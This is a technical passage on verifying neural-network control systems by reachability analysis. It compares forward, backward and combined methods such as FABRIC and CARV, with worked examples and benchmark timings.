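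The forward tube can miss unavoidable collisions and flag avoidable ones. In another example, a point moves right at speed 1 while the controller steers it up or down at a speed of at most 1. Suppose it starts with a horizontal position between 0 and 2 and a height between −2 and 2, and the obstacle covers horizontal positions from 5 to 7 and heights from −4 to 4. A point that starts at (2, 0) can move only 3 units up or down before it reaches the obstacle, so it must crash. The forward tube contains only the positions that, whatever the controller does, some starting point will occupy. It extends only to horizontal position 4, so it misses the obstacle. If the starting heights instead run from −4 to 4 and the obstacle's from −2 to 2, the tube extends to 6 and touches the obstacle, although every starting point can steer around it.

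The forward tube fails because, in its definition, the starting state is chosen after the control and can differ from one control to another. Checking safety means fixing the starting state first and then looking for a control that keeps the system safe. Finding the states that some controller could keep safe, for instance to build a safety filter, therefore requires the backward tube, even if its error grows faster.

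Forward analysis is more convenient when the dynamics depend on time, because the analyst usually knows when the system starts but not when it might fail. Treating time as an extra state variable makes backward analysis possible but adds a dimension to the state space.

### The warning about contracting systems

Mitchell also examines how small errors grow. In his slides, he lists sources of error such as computer rounding, simplified dynamics, and the replacement of a true set with a larger one of a convenient shape. For a continuous-time system, the growth depends on the eigenvalues of the matrix that describes how the velocity changes with the state. A large positive eigenvalue makes forward errors grow quickly. Reversing time changes the sign of every eigenvalue, so a large negative one makes backward errors grow just as quickly.

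He argues that strong contraction is a more common problem than exploding forward errors. Engineers seldom write deterministic models of systems whose forward errors explode, because such systems are unpredictable. Strong contraction makes a system predictable and easy to simulate, and stabilising controllers are designed to produce it.

His example is a toggle circuit, whose output should have twice the period of its input. An earlier forward analysis had shown that a chain of these circuits works as a counter. The circuit contracts so strongly that backward errors could grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³⁰) or more over the short time he simulated. Ordinary computer arithmetic is accurate to about one part in 10¹⁶.

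Sudden events can have the same effect. Mitchell models a block that rocks from side to side, with a reset that scales one state variable each time the block changes sides. If the scaling factor is 0.8, stepping backward through a reset multiplies an error in that variable by only 1.25. For a soft block that settles after one or two rocks, the factor might be 0.001, and each backward step through a reset would multiply the error by 1,000.

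The errors depend on the set the analyst is looking for, so changing the algorithm does not solve the problem. Mitchell proves that when the dynamics can run in reverse, the backward set is the same as the forward set of the reversed system, so a forward algorithm can compute it. Neural methods that search forward over a bounded region avoid inverting the network, but they still look for a set that expands backward wherever the loop contracts. The learned value function showed the same effect when a fixed error moved the edge of the tube further over a longer horizon.

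For methods that compute over-approximations, this growth causes false alarms, not false proofs. It also seems far milder on neural control benchmarks than on Mitchell's circuit. On the aircraft benchmark of Akinwande and colleagues, the box five steps back has about 300,000 times the volume of the unsafe set. Because the volume combines six state variables over five steps, an average growth factor of about 1.5 per variable and step is enough to produce that ratio. A loop that shrinks every variable by a third at each step would cause the same growth without any error.

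### Which direction suits which problem

The table lists the conditions that favour each direction when the analyst uses over-approximations with simple shapes.

| Condition | Favours forward analysis | Favours backward analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of the closed loop | Paths draw together | Paths spread apart, as around an obstacle the controller avoids |
| Size of the two sets | Small initial set, large unsafe set | Small unsafe set, large initial set |
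| Shape of the two sets | The initial set is close to a box | The unsafe set is close to a box and the initial set is irregular or in several pieces |
| Branching | Paths from separate regions merge at the unsafe set | Paths from one initial set part around the unsafe set |
| Limits on the state | Unknown or very wide | Known and tight |
| Long horizon | A forward set soon lies inside an earlier one | A backward set soon lies inside the unsafe set or an earlier backward set |
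| Free control that tries to keep the system safe | Not valid in general | Valid, if the analyst uses the tube |

A single system can meet conditions in both columns. For example, a controller may spread a robot's paths apart to avoid an obstacle and then bring them back together on the way to a goal. The error stays small in a backward computation near the obstacle and in a forward computation near the goal.

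## What is gained by combining forward and backward analysis?

To combine both directions in a proof over T steps, the analyst computes F steps forward from the initial set and B steps backward from the target, with F + B = T, and compares the two results at step F. Akinwande and colleagues call their version FABRIC, short for Forward and Backward Reachability Integration for Certification.

### The meeting rules

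To prove that a system avoids the unsafe set A, the analyst checks that no forward over-approximation for steps 0 to F intersects A, and that the forward over-approximation for step F intersects none of the backward over-approximations P̄₀, P̄₁, …, P̄_B.

The rule is sound because any crash would violate one of these conditions. Suppose a path enters A at step s. If s is at most F, the forward set for step s intersects A. If s is greater than F, the state at step F leads into A in s − F steps, so it lies in both the forward set for step F and one of the backward sets. The backward sets act as an enlarged obstacle that the analyst can reuse for any initial set.

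In the running example, suppose the vehicles start in [5.5, 6] and the horizon is two steps. BReach-LP's two-step set is [−4/9, 5.52], which overlaps the starting interval, so the backward proof fails. One forward step takes the vehicles to [2.75, 3], and BReach-LP's one-step set ends at 2.67. These two sets don't overlap, so the combined proof succeeds.

Comparing the forward set with P̄_B alone is not enough, because backprojection sets need not contain one another. Akinwande and colleagues outlined the strategy in a short January 2026 paper. It requires the forward and backward sets to be disjoint at all times but does not specify which pairs to compare. The FABRIC paper explicitly uses the union of the backward sets and adds the measurements. Both papers use the same arrival rule.

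To prove that the system reaches a goal, we must show that the forward over-approximation at step F lies inside the under-approximation of the goal's B-step backprojection set. Every real state at step F is then one from which the closed loop reaches the goal in B steps. Under a disturbance, we use the must-set to prove arrival and the may-set to prove avoidance, as before.

For the goal [−1, 1] and control limits [−8, 2], the under-approximated backprojection sets found earlier were [2/3, 2] for one step back and [2.35, 4] for two. Vehicles that start in [4, 6] are in [2, 3] after one step and [1, 1.5] after two. Since [1, 1.5] lies inside [2/3, 2], combining two steps forward with one step back proves that every vehicle reaches the goal at the third step. One step forward and two back cannot prove the same result, because [2, 3] extends below 2.35.

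This rule proves that all the vehicles are in the goal at exactly step T. Comparing the forward set with a union of under-approximations for several steps would allow different arrival times. Sidrane and Tumova use this kind of union in their purely backward test.

### When meeting partway improves accuracy

Meeting partway does not always reduce the error. In the previous section's example, with a slope of 0.5 and an error of 0.1 per step, the forward method proves two steps safe for vehicles that start above 4.6, and the backward method does so for those that start above 4.3. Meeting after one step gives a threshold of 4.4. With one state variable, a constant slope and equal errors in both directions, any split gives a threshold between the forward and backward thresholds.

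With several state variables, running forward and backward analyses to meet at an intermediate step can succeed where either analysis alone fails. One example is a plant that rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at every step, with the unsafe square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] and starting states in [1.1, 3.1] × [1.1, 3.1]. A concrete method puts a box around the set after each step.

- **Forward only:** the box after two steps is [−4.1, −0.1] × [0.1, 4.1], which overlaps the unsafe square.
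- **Backward only:** the box one step back is [−1.41, 1.41] in both directions, which overlaps the starting square.
- **One step each way:** the forward box is [−1.41, 1.41] × [1.56, 4.38], which lies above the backward box, so the proof succeeds.

At step 1, one of the two true sets lies above the other, and axis-aligned boxes can separate them. Each set has also been approximated by a box only once. A symbolic forward method could prove the same system safe, but it would have to solve both steps as one problem.

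Shapes other than boxes would help here too. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems With Tunable Accuracy and Efficiency* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2024) computes forward and backward sets with one method based on hybrid zonotopes, so the analyst can compare the two sets without enclosing either in a box.

### What FABRIC measured

Akinwande and colleagues tested the strategy on TORA, Unicycle and Attitude with the same three controller sizes as before. They compared it with OvertPoly, their earlier forward method, run over the whole horizon. The forward half of the strategy mixes concrete and symbolic steps. For Unicycle, it consists of four ten-step runs and one seven-step run. The backward half is fully symbolic and uses refined DRiPy for avoidance and CRISP for arrival.

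The table gives times in seconds, as ranges over the three controllers. The last column adds the two combined times.

| System | Steps forward + backward | Forward only, both properties | Combined, arrival | Combined, avoidance | Combined, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 2.0–3.3 | 10–17 | 6.4–8.9 | 17–26 |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 1,158–2,928 | 261–385 | 260–409 | 521–793 |
| Attitude | 8 + 2 | 5,823–7,223 | 7,350–10,659 | 3,459–4,182 | 10,808–14,841 |

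On TORA, the combined method was about three to five times slower for each property. On Unicycle, it was 4.4 to 7.6 times faster. On Attitude, it was about 1.7 times faster for avoidance and 1.2 to 1.5 times slower for arrival.

Combining forward and backward analysis saves less time when an analyst needs to check both that the system reaches the goal and that it avoids the unsafe set. A single forward run produces sets that can be checked against both. The backward half has to run twice, once to under-approximate the states that reach the goal and once to over-approximate those that reach the unsafe set. With the times for both properties added, the combined method was 2.2 to 3.7 times faster than forward analysis alone on Unicycle, but it took about twice as long on Attitude and eight times as long on TORA.

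These sums may overstate the total time, because both properties could use the same forward half. Even then, the combined analysis would be slower on Attitude and TORA, where the arrival proof alone takes longer than the full forward analysis.

The Unicycle speedup is surprisingly large, given that backward analysis replaces only three of the 50 forward steps. The paper reports only total times, so the cause is unclear. Much of the speedup may come from shorter symbolic problems, since a MILP's solving time can grow exponentially with the number of steps it covers. A forward-only run split at step 47 would show how much of the gain comes from working backward, but the comparison does not include one.

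Combining the two analyses also weakens an assumption about the operating region. A fully backward proof needs the region to contain the starting states, but the published region for Unicycle doesn't. With three backward steps, the region only has to contain the states from step 47 onward, and the analyst can use the forward set to check directly that it contains the states at step 47.

A faster forward method could reduce the advantage of combining forward and backward analysis. CLIPPER, the solver from *Closing the Loop*, uses only forward analysis. It treats the whole horizon as one network-like graph and computes bounds on it using GPUs. When the bounds are too loose, it splits a neuron's input range or the state at some intermediate step. On a 50-step Unicycle problem, it took 79 seconds, compared with 3,941 seconds for OvertPoly.

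The CLIPPER and FABRIC papers use different versions of the benchmarks, so their times are not directly comparable. OvertPoly took 562 seconds on the TORA problem in the CLIPPER tests but two or three seconds in the FABRIC tests. Still, CLIPPER's lead over OvertPoly on Unicycle is much larger than FABRIC's. An analyst could also use CLIPPER for the forward half of a combined proof.

### Why a backward step usually costs more

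The MILP for a backward step contains the same plant and network constraints as the MILP for a forward step, plus the condition that the next state lies in the target. It also has to cover every current state in the domain, whereas a forward step covers only the set that the analyst has already computed. The Unicycle's starting positions, for example, span 0.05 in each direction, while its operating region spans 24.

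More neurons can switch over a wider domain, and the bounds on the plant must be looser. In the running example, the neuron stays active for vehicles in [5, 6], so the forward step needs no binary variable, while a first DRiPy pass over [−8, 8] needs one.

Ten passes of DRiPy's refinement on Attitude require solving 120 MILPs, compared with 12 for a single forward calculation. Proving arrival takes still more computation, because CRISP must first compute the outer set and then run a forward check on each candidate.

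Dividing the published run times by the number of steps gives a rough comparison in seconds per step. The backward figures come from the separate five-step tests described earlier.

| System | Forward only | Backward over-approximation (DRiPy) | Backward under-approximation (CRISP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 0.10–0.16 | 1.0–1.3 | 1.7–2.8 |
| Unicycle | 23–59 | 25–380 | 23–38 |
| Attitude | 582–722 | 125–233 | 1,059–1,145 |

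On TORA, a backward step takes at least roughly ten times as long as a forward step. On Attitude, a backward over-approximation takes less time per step than forward analysis, while an under-approximation takes more. This matches the combined results for avoidance and arrival. The solver's time limit may explain part of the Attitude figures. Forward analysis of the largest controller took 7,223 seconds, close to the 7,200 seconds that twelve solver calls would take if each ran to the 600-second limit.

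### Using one direction's sets as the other's domain

The analyst can also use the results of each analysis in the other at every step. If a path enters A at step T, its state at any earlier step k lies in both the forward set for step k and the backprojection set for the remaining T − k steps. Bounds on the network therefore only have to hold where these two sets overlap. If the sets do not overlap at some step, no such path exists. The analyst repeats the argument for each step T at which a crash could happen.

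A forward set can tighten a backward step. For example, vehicles that start in [5, 6] are in [2.5, 3] after one step. This interval overlaps BReach-LP's one-step set, [−2/3, 8/3], so the meeting rule cannot prove that the vehicles avoid the obstacle. BReach-LP computed its set by bounding the neuron over [−2/3, 6]. If the relaxation domain is [2.5, 3] instead, the neuron is always active, the control is exactly −x, and the next position is at least 1.25. No state in the domain reaches the obstacle, which proves that the vehicles avoid it.

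Backward analysis can also reduce the set of starts that forward analysis must follow. Suppose the vehicles start in [4.5, 8]. BReach-LP's two-step set ends at 5.52, so a vehicle that starts above 5.52 cannot be in the obstacle after two steps. Forward analysis then only has to follow the vehicles in [4.5, 5.52]. They move to [2.25, 2.76] and then to [1.13, 1.38], which misses the obstacle. The one-step set ends at 2.67, below all the starts, so no vehicle can crash at the first step.

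In this example, forward analysis alone would also have succeeded, because the neuron stays active along every path that starts on the right. Combining the two analyses helps more when a forward set is wide enough for neurons to switch but only a small part of it can lead to the target. However, a backward set computed on a forward domain applies only to the initial set from which that domain was computed.

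Akinwande and colleagues cite one application of this idea to neural controllers, *Verifying Neural Network Controlled Systems by Combining Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which they say uses forward and backward analysis to refine domains when the plant is linear. INVPROP does something similar inside a network.

FABRIC only compares the results of its forward and backward analyses. Its backward analysis starts from the whole operating region. Starting the earliest backward step from the forward set for step F would require no extra computation, since that set is already available. But with B = 1, the calculation would be a forward step with an added target constraint, as in the [2.5, 3] example.

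### Letting the unsafe set guide forward refinement

An analyst can use the unsafe set to guide a forward proof without computing any backward sets. *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober and How, 2024) presents an algorithm, CARV, based on the observation that a loose forward set does no harm unless it intersects the unsafe set. CARV uses fast concrete calculations to compute boxes until one intersects the unsafe set. It then looks for an earlier box that a symbolic calculation has already tightened and recomputes the intersecting box from there. If that fails, it rebuilds a chain of symbolic boxes from the initial set, each at most a chosen number of steps after the previous one.

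For the rotating plant, CARV would find that the box after two steps overlaps the unsafe square, and would recompute that box from the start as a single problem. The new box is [−3.1, −1.1] × [1.1, 3.1], which does not overlap the square.

Rober and How tested CARV on a ground robot that steers around two circular obstacles for 52 steps. The robot has three state variables, and its network has hidden layers of 40, 20 and 10 neurons.

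| Method | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Split the initial set into 648 cells | 540 s | safe, using all 32 GB of memory |
| Symbolic at every step | out of memory after 40 sets | none |
| Symbolic every 10 steps | 9.7 s | not proved |
| CARV, links of at most 10 steps | 9.3 s | safe |

CARV used only concrete boxes up to step 35, when one conflicted with the second obstacle. The fixed-schedule method took about as long but did not tighten the boxes that mattered. Rober and How tested intervals of 6 to 24 steps between symbolic calculations. The fixed schedule succeeded only at 8 steps, while CARV succeeded at every tested interval of 8 or more.

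CARV also proved safety with larger obstacles than the fixed schedule could handle. When Rober and How increased the radius of both obstacles, the fixed schedule could no longer prove safety after an increase of 0.002. CARV still could at an increase of 0.29, close to the limit of 0.33 for any method that uses boxes.

They note that a backward version is possible. It would compute cheap backprojection boxes and refine them only when they touch the initial set.

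### Where to split the horizon

Little is known about the best values of F and B. Akinwande and colleagues expect F to be larger than B because backward steps usually take more computation, and at least three quarters of the steps in each of their tests were forward. They tested only one split for each system and left the search for the best one to future work.

Accuracy also depends on the split. The table shows which of the vehicles on the right in the running example can be proved safe for two steps using BReach-LP's sets.

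| Steps forward + backward | Starting positions proved safe |
|---|---|
| 2 + 0 | above 4, the exact answer |
| 1 + 1 | above 5.33 |
| 0 + 2 | above 5.52 |

Each additional forward step helps here because the forward sets are exact. For the rotating plant with concrete boxes, only the split with one forward step and one backward step succeeds.

The robot experiment suggests that a split chosen in advance could be fragile in the same way as a fixed refinement schedule. An alternative is to run forward analysis with boxes that are quick to compute until one touches the unsafe set, then work backward from the unsafe set over the few steps before that contact. The step at which contact occurs would then determine F and B. Neither paper tests this approach.
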